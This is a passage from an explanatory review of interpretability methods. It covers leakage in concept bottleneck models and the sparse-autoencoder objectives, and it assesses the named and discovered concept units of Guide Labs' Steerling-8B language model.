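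Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottlenecks on artificial data, both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced every concept value with the true label, one model was as accurate as the true labels allow, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is informative but far from perfect. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, but the fourth predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

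Bottlenecks that rely on CLIP scores seem particularly prone to leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept values among the training images, so that a unit's name is unrelated to what the unit learns. A model that depended on the named concepts should then lose its accuracy. A CLIP-based bottleneck leaked strongly, because its last layer could still predict the category from the continuous values.

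Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace all this to the concept loss. The loss requires only that the label be recoverable from the unit, so a unit that somehow encoded the whole photograph could still have a perfect concept loss. The label therefore sets the minimum that a unit must encode, but the unit can also carry unlabelled structure.

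### Removing the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing requirement as a third loss, which penalises a unit for any variation that its label does not predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the unit's target before the sigmoid is fixed at 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Both red-winged species have the same target, so any gap between the unit's values for them now increases the loss.

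They tested this on artificial images of a coloured object in a room. The task was to name the object's shape, and the floor and wall colours had no labels. In an ordinary bottleneck, the units removed about 18% of the uncertainty about those colours and about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which didn't help with the task. With the strongest penalty, both figures fell to zero, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. On bird images, accuracy fell much less, from 77.6% to 73.5%, but the penalty removed only part of the extra information. The method may also be hard to tune, since Almudévar and colleagues report concept accuracies of about 96% on birds, whereas Alshami and colleagues got only 72% when they trained the same kind of model.

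A simpler remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the last layers. Researchers call these hard concepts, and the unrounded ones soft. Rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into 1, and the difference between the two species disappears. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard bottlenecks, but the price in accuracy varied enormously between three collections of photographs:

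| Collection | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (labelled object parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (labelled object parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

The difference comes mostly from the concept lists. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 categories, and many categories share the same parts, so even a classifier given the true concept labels got only about 12% right. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that standard, roughly 60 points of the soft models' accuracy on PartImageNet is leakage. On birds, hard concepts hardly reduce accuracy, probably because the 112 labels are set species by species and so nearly identify the species.

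Hard concepts can also leak information. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, whatever the units are named. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. The leakage score that Alshami and colleagues use is computed for one unit at a time, so it could miss a code spread over several units.

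### Correcting a unit by hand

A bottleneck also lets a person intervene. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can set the bone-spur unit to "no" and the last layers will recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee X-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once all ten were correct, as one would expect, because its last layers had learned from true concept labels.

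Leakage can make a true correction produce a wrong answer. Suppose a birdwatcher sees the "red wing" unit at 0.6, knows the wing is red, and sets the unit to 1. The last layers have learned to associate high values with the other species, so the model picks the wrong one. Koh and colleagues saw this in a knee model with a very low λ, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

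Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage need not have this effect, and that banning it often does more harm than good. With only 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck without leakage identified 48% of the species correctly, while one with an added unlabelled channel identified 73%. The leaky model was also more accurate on average across tests that corrected increasing numbers of concepts. It was essential to include a loss for the model's accuracy after every concept had been corrected. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same in both models. He argues that when the concept list is incomplete, the list can't fully explain either model's answers, so it makes sense to choose the more accurate one. That is persuasive for someone who mainly wants accuracy and useful corrections, but less so for someone who wants to know everything the answer depends on,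 since the leaky model's answers depend on things that nobody has listed.

In practice, people also correct only a few concepts and leave the rest. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on bird photographs, using 50 concepts at a time and correcting them one by one in 512 random orders. Models trained with the loss for full correction did better on average once every concept was correct, but 91.2% of the sequences passed through a stage that was worse than no correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This cut the share to 51.4%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 78%. The average worst increase in the task loss along a sequence also fell, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The remaining harm is therefore very small on average, although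 larger errors may remain on a few photographs.

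## How does training without labels produce units nobody specified?

Every training objective rewards some activations over others, so units take a definite form even when nobody labels them. Different objectives produce different kinds of unit, and a small example makes them easier to compare. Suppose one layer of the bird classifier has only two neurons but stores three features, each as an arrow of length 1 in a plane:

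- red wing at 0 degrees: (1, 0)
- hooked beak at 120 degrees: (−0.5, 0.87)
- marsh reeds at 240 degrees: (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in brackets are the activations of the two neurons. If a photograph shows several of the features, their arrows add up. All three features are equally common, but rare enough that most photographs show no more than one.

### What each objective rewards

Training for prediction reinforces any internal unit that reduces mistakes, which is how Othello-GPT came to encode "mine" and "yours" and InceptionV1 came to have high-low frequency detectors. But it barely constrains how the information is arranged, because if the directions that encode it are rotated, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation and produce the same output. Large models also store more structure than their objectives require, so *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse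 Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching them for patterns that scientists have missed.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. It needs no labels because it is trained to minimize the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. If the code has fewer numbers than the input, training keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation. With a linear encoder and decoder, this amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Those directions need not match any single feature. In the example, the data vary equally in all directions, so a one-number code loses half the variance whichever direction it uses, and every direction responds to at least two of the three features. PCA can also overlook a feature that never varies.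 Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that it may ignore "dog head" in a set of dog photographs that all show a head.

K-means clustering sorts inputs into a fixed number of groups, keeping each input as close as possible to the average of its group. Each resulting unit represents membership in one group. If every photograph showed exactly one feature at the same strength, three clusters would match the three features. But a bird with both a red wing and a hooked beak lies at 60 degrees, halfway between two clusters, and has to join one of them. The code then omits the other feature. It also doesn't record how strong a feature is, so a faint red wing and a vivid one get the same code.

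Vector quantisation builds this kind of clustering into a network. In the VQ-VAE, which Aaron van den Oord, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017, the network replaces the encoder's output at each position of an image with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The decoder rebuilds the image from those entries alone. Because the entries are discrete and the network reuses them across images, they are closer to symbols than the other units in this section. Some entries learned from speech roughly match phonemes. A red wing and a hooked beak can have separate entries if they are at different positions, but features at the same position must share one, so the codebook needs an entry for each combination. Twenty features that can each be present or absent would need over a million entries.

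Reconstruction with sparsity allows more units than dimensions, but only a few units can be active at once. An input with two features can use two units, one for each feature, so twenty units are enough to represent all of the roughly one million combinations of twenty features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The two neurons in the example cannot separate the three features by themselves. The first is 1 for a red wing and −0.5 for either of the others, and the second is 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Choosing different axes doesn't help, because two perpendicular axes point in directions 90 or 180 degrees apart, so at most one of three arrows 120 degrees apart can lie on an axis. No weighted sum of the two activations can isolate a feature either. The three arrows add up to zero, so the weighted sum's values for the three features also add up to zero, and a readout that is 1 for red wings can't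 be 0 for both of the others.

A sparse code has three non-negative strengths, one per arrow. For a red wing alone, the code (1, 0, 0) reproduces the activations exactly. So does (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel, as they did for red, green and blue. Since both codes are exact, the method also keeps the sum of the strengths as small as possible. That sum is 1 for the first code, 2.5 for the second, and above 1 for every other exact code.

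For a red wing and a hooked beak together, the same rule selects (1, 1, 0). This result depends on banning negative strengths, because a strength of −1 for "marsh reeds" would otherwise give the same point with a single active unit.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the general conditions under which exact recovery is possible if the arrows are already known: few enough features are active, and the arrows are distinct enough that no two sparse codes give the same activations. Someone studying a trained model also has to learn the arrows from many examples.

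### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the arrows together with a fast way of computing the strengths. From a list of activations *x*, it computes a longer list of units *z* and then a reconstruction *x̂*:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, and *z* contains the strengths. The standard loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

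where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. Builders usually fix the length of each learned direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser, by halving every strength and doubling every arrow.

The penalty makes even the right units too weak. If a single feature has strength *s*, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the unit records a red wing of strength 1 as 0.9, and anything weaker than 0.1 as 0.

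The top-k variant drops the penalty and limits the number of active units directly:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖².

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and b_pre is a learned offset. Suppose *k* is 2 and each unit's encoder weights equal its arrow. A red wing alone then gives the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5. TopK keeps the 1 and one of the negative values, which the ReLU turns into zero. The red wing keeps its full strength, but the limit of *k* active units is the same for simple and complicated inputs.

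*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) tried both the standard penalty and a top-k code while looking for political partisanship inside a language model, expanding 4,096 activations into 32,768 units. With the standard penalty, the reconstruction was good but the codes were not sparse. At layer 18, a top-k code with 64 active units captured most, but not all, of the information about partisanship. In earlier layers, partisanship seemed to be spread over more directions than a code of that size could capture efficiently.

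Neither loss refers to human concepts. The hope that the units will match concepts depends on the assumption, stated by Peng and colleagues, that a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee units that people can interpret, although they often found such units in practice.

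Sparsity can even favour a unit that wrongly merges two features. Suppose red wings and marsh reeds always appear together in the training photographs, and a larger layer stores them as perpendicular arrows. Two separate units of strength 1 add 2λ to the loss. One unit pointing halfway between the arrows reproduces the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so it adds only 1.41λ. The top-k version favours the merged unit too, because it takes one place instead of two. To separate the features, training would need photographs that show one without the other.

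### From image segments to sparse autoencoders

Before 2019, researchers generally had to choose concepts and collect examples of each to find out which ones an image classifier used. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that people might not think of the right concepts. Their method, ACE, takes about 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail. It enlarges every segment to full size, runs it through the network and groups the activations by k-means clustering. After ACE discards outliers, each cluster is a candidate concept. ACE then measures a concept's importance as the share of the class's images for which a small shift in activations towards the concept would raise the network's score for that class.

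For basketball photographs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48. They also asked about 30 people to find the odd one out among six segments. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts labelled by humans. When people described a cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most popular word or a synonym.

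Most of these concepts therefore probably had names, although nobody had labelled them. The method makes this likely because it discards segments that are too rare to form a cluster. It also tends to cut images along visible boundaries, which would probably split the contrast that a high-low frequency detector responds to. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, describes successors that added criteria to the clustering, masked unimportant regions first, or arranged the clusters in a hierarchy.

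Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced clustering with matrix factorisation, so that one piece of an image could contain several concepts. CRAFT collects the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. The crops' activations form a table **A** with one row per crop, which CRAFT approximates as a product of two smaller tables:

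minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

**W** holds the concept directions, and **U** holds the strength of each concept in each crop. Because the matrices have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another, which encourages them to correspond to parts. For "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade, a human head, jeans and vegetation. When the classifier mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the concept may separate into clearer ones.

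Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that k-means, PCA, non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders all solve this same approximation problem under different constraints. They compared the first three on ten classes of photographs. For one of the networks, ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Zeros in the code | Change between samples of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
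| PCA | Perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | One concept per input | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative entries | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs best, but its concepts change most between samples. Factorisation falls between the other two methods on all three measures. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottlenecks, whose units are also non-negative strengths of a set of directions, but labels determine those directions.

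Sparse coding is decades old, but two papers in 2023, one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and the other by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Each autoencoder learned a single large set of directions for text in general, rather than a few concepts for one class. Some units responded to things like Arabic text and scientific citations. Each unit is a candidate concept, and researchers work out what it might mean from the texts that activate it most.

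Rao and colleagues reversed the usual order of building a concept bottleneck. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations, gave each unit the closest of 20,000 common English words, and then trained a classifier on the units. Every unit gets a word this way, even if no word fits. In a user study, units that matched their word poorly also tended to activate on less consistent sets of images.

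Other versions look for more specific concepts. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) compared good and bad continuations from the same chess position. The loss pushes one group of units to take the same values on both continuations and another group to be active on only one. Some units seemed to track ideas such as a threat from a rook. But a probe for telling good continuations from bad scored 0.57 with the second group and 0.54 with the first, where 1 is perfect, so the separation was weak.

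Choi and colleagues' method addresses a fault in the encoder. In the two-neuron example, a red wing and a hooked beak together give the activations (0.5, 0.87), and an encoder whose weights equal the arrows assigns each unit 0.5 instead of 1. No ReLU encoder can recover the exact values for every feature on its own and every pair. Choi and colleagues therefore search for the best sparse code separately for each input, re-estimate the strengths of the active units without the penalty, and then update the directions.

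They tested this on artificial data whose true directions were known. Each input had 768 activations and about 60 active features. With 3,072 equally common features, the directions found by a top-k autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 features, the average was 0.18. The new method recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, and on real models its separate runs gave more similar results. Choi and colleagues note that nobody knows which artificial setting is most like a real model, so a sparse autoencoder's success on easy data is limited evidence that it finds a real model's features.

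### Known and unknown concepts

Two large comparisons in early 2025 raised doubts about whether sparse autoencoders are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Some probes used a language model's activations directly, with five standard methods. Others used up to 128 sparse-autoencoder units, chosen because their average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data, as someone would if they didn't know the best method in advance.

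This procedure picked the sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including the probe as an option slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, conditions in which one might expect a short list of meaningful units to help.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers in two language models. The detection task was to tell whether a passage contained the concept, and the score was the chance that a passage with the concept ranked above one without it. The steering task was to make the model's answer include the concept while staying fluent and relevant, and answers were scored from 0 to 2.

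| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the unit with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate descriptions, rather than the units themselves, caused much of the failure. Choosing units this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the sparse autoencoder at steering, another case of a direction that carries information without much effect on the output.

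After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues replied that detection and steering are the wrong tests for sparse autoencoders, because both start from a known concept. Other methods work well when the concept is known, since a probe can use the original activations and language models are trained to follow instructions. They argue that the advantage of sparse autoencoders is that researchers can use them to find candidate concepts when they don't know which ones to look for.

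They explain the detection results by arguing that units computed from activations can't contain more information than the activations. This is true, but a less complete code can still be easier to learn from when examples are scarce. The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues are better evidence that such a code usually isn't easier to learn from.

The main evidence for the positive half of the argument comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some of the same people. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a top-k autoencoder on numerical summaries of texts, selects units that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe each selected unit. Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

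This works only if the description matches the unit well, and Movva and colleagues prove how well it has to match. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome (between 0 and 1) between texts with and without a property. Then

|S(description) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − m) / q.

Here *m* is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the description or the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit, whichever is smaller. *q* is the smaller of the share of texts that don't activate the unit and the share that don't fit the description. Suppose the unit and the description each pick out 10% of texts, so *q* is 0.9, and the unit's *S* is 0.30. If *m* is 0.95, the description's *S* must be at least 0.24. If *m* is 0.8, this minimum falls to 0.08.

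*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compared HypotheSAEs with other methods on restaurant reviews, speeches from the US Congress, and pairs of headlines that a website had randomly shown to its readers. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a language model checked them against texts that the method had not seen. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. A longer run on the speeches produced 33 significant hypotheses, 28 of which still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers controlled for a well-known list of partisan phrases.

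HypotheSAEs found 15 significant hypotheses each for reviews, speeches and headlines, while a clustering method found 12, 10 and 1. Two headlines for the same story usually share a topic, so a method that sorts texts by topic probably finds few differences between them.

Peng and colleagues also cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After the model finished a first line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. Experiments that altered the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A researcher could have tested for this with a probe, but only after guessing that they should look for "rabbit".

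An unreliable unit can still be useful for discovery. Once someone has described the concept it suggests, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the unit, so a mistaken hypothesis will fail when they check it. Detection and steering continue to rely on the unit, so its errors directly affect the result.

As Peng and colleagues note, "unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept as the answer beforehand, so surprise and rabbits count as unknown even though both have names. HypotheSAEs is also poorly suited to finding unnamed concepts, because its hypotheses are written descriptions, and a unit that no description fits well is unlikely to produce a successful hypothesis. The results are therefore good evidence that sparse autoencoders can find relevant unlabelled concepts, but they provide little evidence about concepts people have no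 description for.

### Objections and later results

The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't fit all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for misleading correlations and faulty labels in datasets, where the problem is not known in advance. Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for this at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. Peng and colleagues discuss only that paper's detection tasks. They accept that their division may be too strong, and that someone could reasonably consider known concepts, such as those involved in steering, the more important problem.

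Newer evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders can also do well with known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched units to the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a suitable steering strength for each. On several of the forums, steering was about as good as the fine-tuning result in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. The result shows that some units steer well, but because they kept only the best matches, it doesn't show that a good unit exists for any concept someone might choose. It also suggests that poor descriptions and badly chosen strengths explain part of the earlier failure.

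Recent work on discovery addresses the problem of having too many candidates. If a researcher tests 1,000 units unrelated to an outcome, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines the large set of hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder with statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

A real correlation can still be uninteresting. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a way to compare texts within conditions that researchers specify, such as the policy area or period. In speeches in Congress, both the ordinary selection method and an adjusted one found that Republicans made more requests for unanimous consent to procedural steps, such as scheduling a committee meeting. Such requests often come from whoever is managing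 the chamber's business, so the difference may reflect which party was in control more than what its members believed.

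## Can one model hold named and unnamed units side by side?

When the labels for a concept bottleneck omit useful information, an added channel of unlabelled units can carry it, as in the test with 22 bird concepts. One model can therefore hold both kinds of unit, but its builders need some way to ensure that the named units represent the concepts they are named after and that the unnamed units are worth interpreting.

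In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which apply this idea to models that generate data. According to Guide Labs, an AI company Ismail co-founded, everything such a model generates passes through a set of labelled concepts and an unlabelled channel, which carries information the labels don't cover. An additional loss pushes the channel's directions to be perpendicular to those of the labelled concepts, so that the two encode different information. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger model built on the same principle.

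### One hidden state in three parts

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion weights. During training, it learns to fill in missing tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Its 32 layers turn each position in the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 activations. In most language models, an output layer converts this list directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary, but in Steerling-8B the list first passes through a concept module.

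The module computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named units and 101,196 discovered ones. Every unit has its own direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each direction by its unit's strength and adds up the results, which gives a named part and a discovered part. It subtracts both from the hidden state and keeps whatever is left as a residual, so that

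hidden state = named part + discovered part + residual.

Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is also a sum of three terms. Suppose someone asks about putting all their savings into one stock, and the token "risk" gets a score of 4.0. The named part might contribute 2.0, the discovered part 1.5 and the residual 0.5. Within the named part, "Risk and Danger" might contribute 1.6 (a strength of 0.8 times the 2.0 it would add at full strength) and "Investing and Capital Markets" the other 0.4. If an engineer sets "Risk and Danger" to zero and holds the residual fixed, the score falls to 2.4. If the program recomputed the residual instead, the residual would grow by exactly what the engineer had removed, and the score would return to 4.0.

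The three parts add up exactly, regardless of what the units have learned. Even if every unit had a random direction, the residual would make up the difference. Guide Labs calls such a split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Whether the split means anything depends on how training shapes the parts.

### How the named units learn

Guide Labs generated the labels for the named units automatically. It had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to mark those concepts in 11 billion passages. People in a small study generally found the concept names fitting.

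A passage of web text has around 150 tokens, and a label says only that a concept appears somewhere in it. The concept loss therefore treats a unit's strengths as probabilities and computes the chance that the concept appears at least once:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here *k₁*, *k₂* and so on are the unit's strengths at the hidden tokens of the passage. In an example from Guide Labs, "Alice likes ice cream" is labelled "Dessert". If two of its tokens are hidden and the "Dessert" unit has strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 there, the combined probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Without the label, the same strengths would give a cross-entropy of −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

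Under this rule, a high strength at "Alice" satisfies the loss just as well as one at "ice cream", so the unit doesn't have to respond at the right word. Small strengths also accumulate across a passage. A strength of 0.01 at each of 150 hidden tokens gives a combined probability of 78%, so training pushes a unit's strength very close to zero in passages without its label.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025), Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo say that a missing label means "unknown" and not "absent", but they use standard cross-entropy, which counts it as absent. If the labels are incomplete, a named unit may therefore learn the labelling model's omissions along with the concept.

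Early in training, the named units' predictions are poor, and later the prediction loss can make them leak. Guide Labs counters both problems with teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted named part with one computed from the labels. It does this at every step at first, about half the time later, and not at all by the end of the last training stage, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. When Guide Labs phased out teacher forcing early in a smaller test model, the model predicted text equally well, but its named directions fitted their names less closely. On a five-point scale for how well a unit's top tokens match its name, the average was about 2.6 instead of 3.7.

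### How the discovered units learn

The discovered units have no labels, so their target is whatever the labelled concepts leave out:

target = hidden state − named part computed from the labels.

If a hidden state were (3, 2) and the labelled concepts accounted for (2, 0.5), the target would be (1, 1.5). The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the discovered part and this target, so a discovered part of (1, 1) would have a loss of 0.25.

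Reconstruction alone doesn't stop the discovered units from repeating information already in the named units, so Guide Labs adds an independence penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between the numbers in the named part and those in the discovered part, measured across many tokens. This differs from the perpendicular directions in the earlier generative models, because two perpendicular directions can still always be active together.

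The penalty detects only linear relationships. Suppose a named unit has a strength of 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and a discovered unit is active only when that strength is 0.5. Their covariance is zero, although the named unit completely determines the discovered one. Guide Labs chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear, and it considers linear independence sufficient for dividing up a score without counting anything twice. That is a sensible reason to use a linear measure for dividing the score, but linear independence doesn't mean that the two parts represent different things.

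Research on other methods gives further reason for caution. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested several ways of extracting concepts from a language model, using data in which the concepts were correlated to varying degrees. Even well-founded measures based on correlation did not predict how well people could steer the model. Changing one concept also generally changed others.

The penalty could also discourage accurate units. British spelling is presumably more common in passages about English football than elsewhere. If "English football" is a named concept, a unit that tracked British spelling perfectly would correlate with it and increase the penalty. Many real concepts are correlated, so zero correlation is not always the right goal.

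The two parts became harder to separate late in training. The penalty stayed low for the first two-thirds of the main run, then rose sharply as the program hid more of each text and the model relied more on its own concept predictions. For the last training stage, Guide Labs extended the penalty to the residual, and the measured dependence between the named and discovered parts fell by 19%.

Training also uses residual dropout, which randomly removes some of the residual so that the model relies on it less. The dropout rate is 10% at first and 30% in the last stage. Guide Labs measures the result as the concept module's share of a score. In the "risk" example, that share is (2.0 + 1.5) / 4.0, or 87.5%, and the average for the finished Steerling-8B is 87.6%.

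This measure combines the named and discovered parts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on concepts with names. It also ignores signs. With contributions of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, the module's share would still be 87.5%, even though the total score would be only 1.0 and the residual would be half of that.

### Are the discovered units really discoveries?

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) presents thousands of units as concepts that the model learned without supervision. One responds to British spelling, one to typing errors, and one to "you" in six languages. Another separates numbers written as words from numbers written as digits, and another responds to broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text's encoding.

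If nobody labelled these concepts, the model formed units for them by itself. But the concepts already have names, since a copy editor has words for all of them and could have labelled examples. Guide Labs introduces its results with a much harder question, which is what AlphaGo had learned when it played its surprising move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The published examples are far from answering a question like that.

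The method for reading the units also favours familiar concepts. Guide Labs multiplies a unit's direction by the output weights to find the tokens whose scores the unit raises most. If those tokens share a recognisable theme, such as British spelling in "colour", "favour" and "organise", the unit gets a name. A unit that responds when a sentence conflicts with something several paragraphs earlier would have no typical words to raise, so its top tokens might look random. The method also shows only which tokens a unit makes more likely, and a unit can be active in one situation while raising tokens that belong to another.

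Guide Labs compared the two kinds of unit on four measures. It computed the first from the model's own directions and got the other three by giving a language model each unit's top tokens and name.

| Measure | Typical named unit | Typical discovered unit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35–0.45 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Crispness (0–10) | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Usefulness (0–10) | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Controversy (0–10) | 0–2 | 0–2 |

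The company concludes that the discovered units are "not filler". That is probably right for many of them, since the coherence scores of the two groups overlap considerably. But the groups differ most clearly on the one measure that doesn't depend on a language model's ratings. A language model may rate a unit too highly when it sees a plausible name next to a list of words, so the similar ratings are weak evidence that all of the roughly 100,000 units correspond to concepts.

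### Does anything reward one concept per unit?

Training on labels pushes each named unit to respond to one concept. Nothing in training does this for individual discovered units, because the reconstruction loss and the independence penalty depend only on the sum of the discovered units' contributions.

Suppose the information left over by the labels includes British spelling, which adds (1, 0) to the target, and typing errors, which add (0, 1). Two clean units would have exactly those directions. But a unit P with direction (1, −1) and a unit Q with direction (0, 2) work just as well:

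| Text contains | Target | Clean units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | (1, 0) | Spelling at 1 | P at 1, Q at 0.5 |
| Typing errors | (0, 1) | Errors at 1 | Q at 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 1) | Spelling at 1, errors at 1 | P at 1, Q at 1 |

Q responds to both patterns, yet the two solutions have the same reconstruction loss and independence penalty. The prediction loss also doesn't determine which solution the model learns, because Guide Labs prevents it from adjusting the discovered units directly.

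Sparsity somewhat favours the clean units, because they represent British spelling with one active unit instead of two. In the last training stage, Guide Labs allows at most 128 discovered units and 32 named ones to be active at each position. But that stage covers only 150 billion of the 1.35 trillion training tokens, and the main run did not limit how many discovered units could be active. Sparsity can also favour a merged unit when two patterns always appear together, as it can in ordinary sparse autoencoders.

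The module has 134,928 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Guide Labs nevertheless argues that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction. The 101,196 discovered directions are especially crowded, because Guide Labs saves memory by building them all from 256 shared directions, which confines them to 256 dimensions.

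In a smaller test model, raising the number of discovered units from three to five times the number of named units brought no measurable improvement. Both versions had the same 256 dimensions, so the extra units could only point in new directions within the same small space. The result therefore doesn't show that the smaller number is enough for everything there is to discover. When Guide Labs let the discovered directions vary freely, the concept module's share of the scores rose from about 80% to about 90%, so the number of dimensions seems to be a tighter limit than the number of units.

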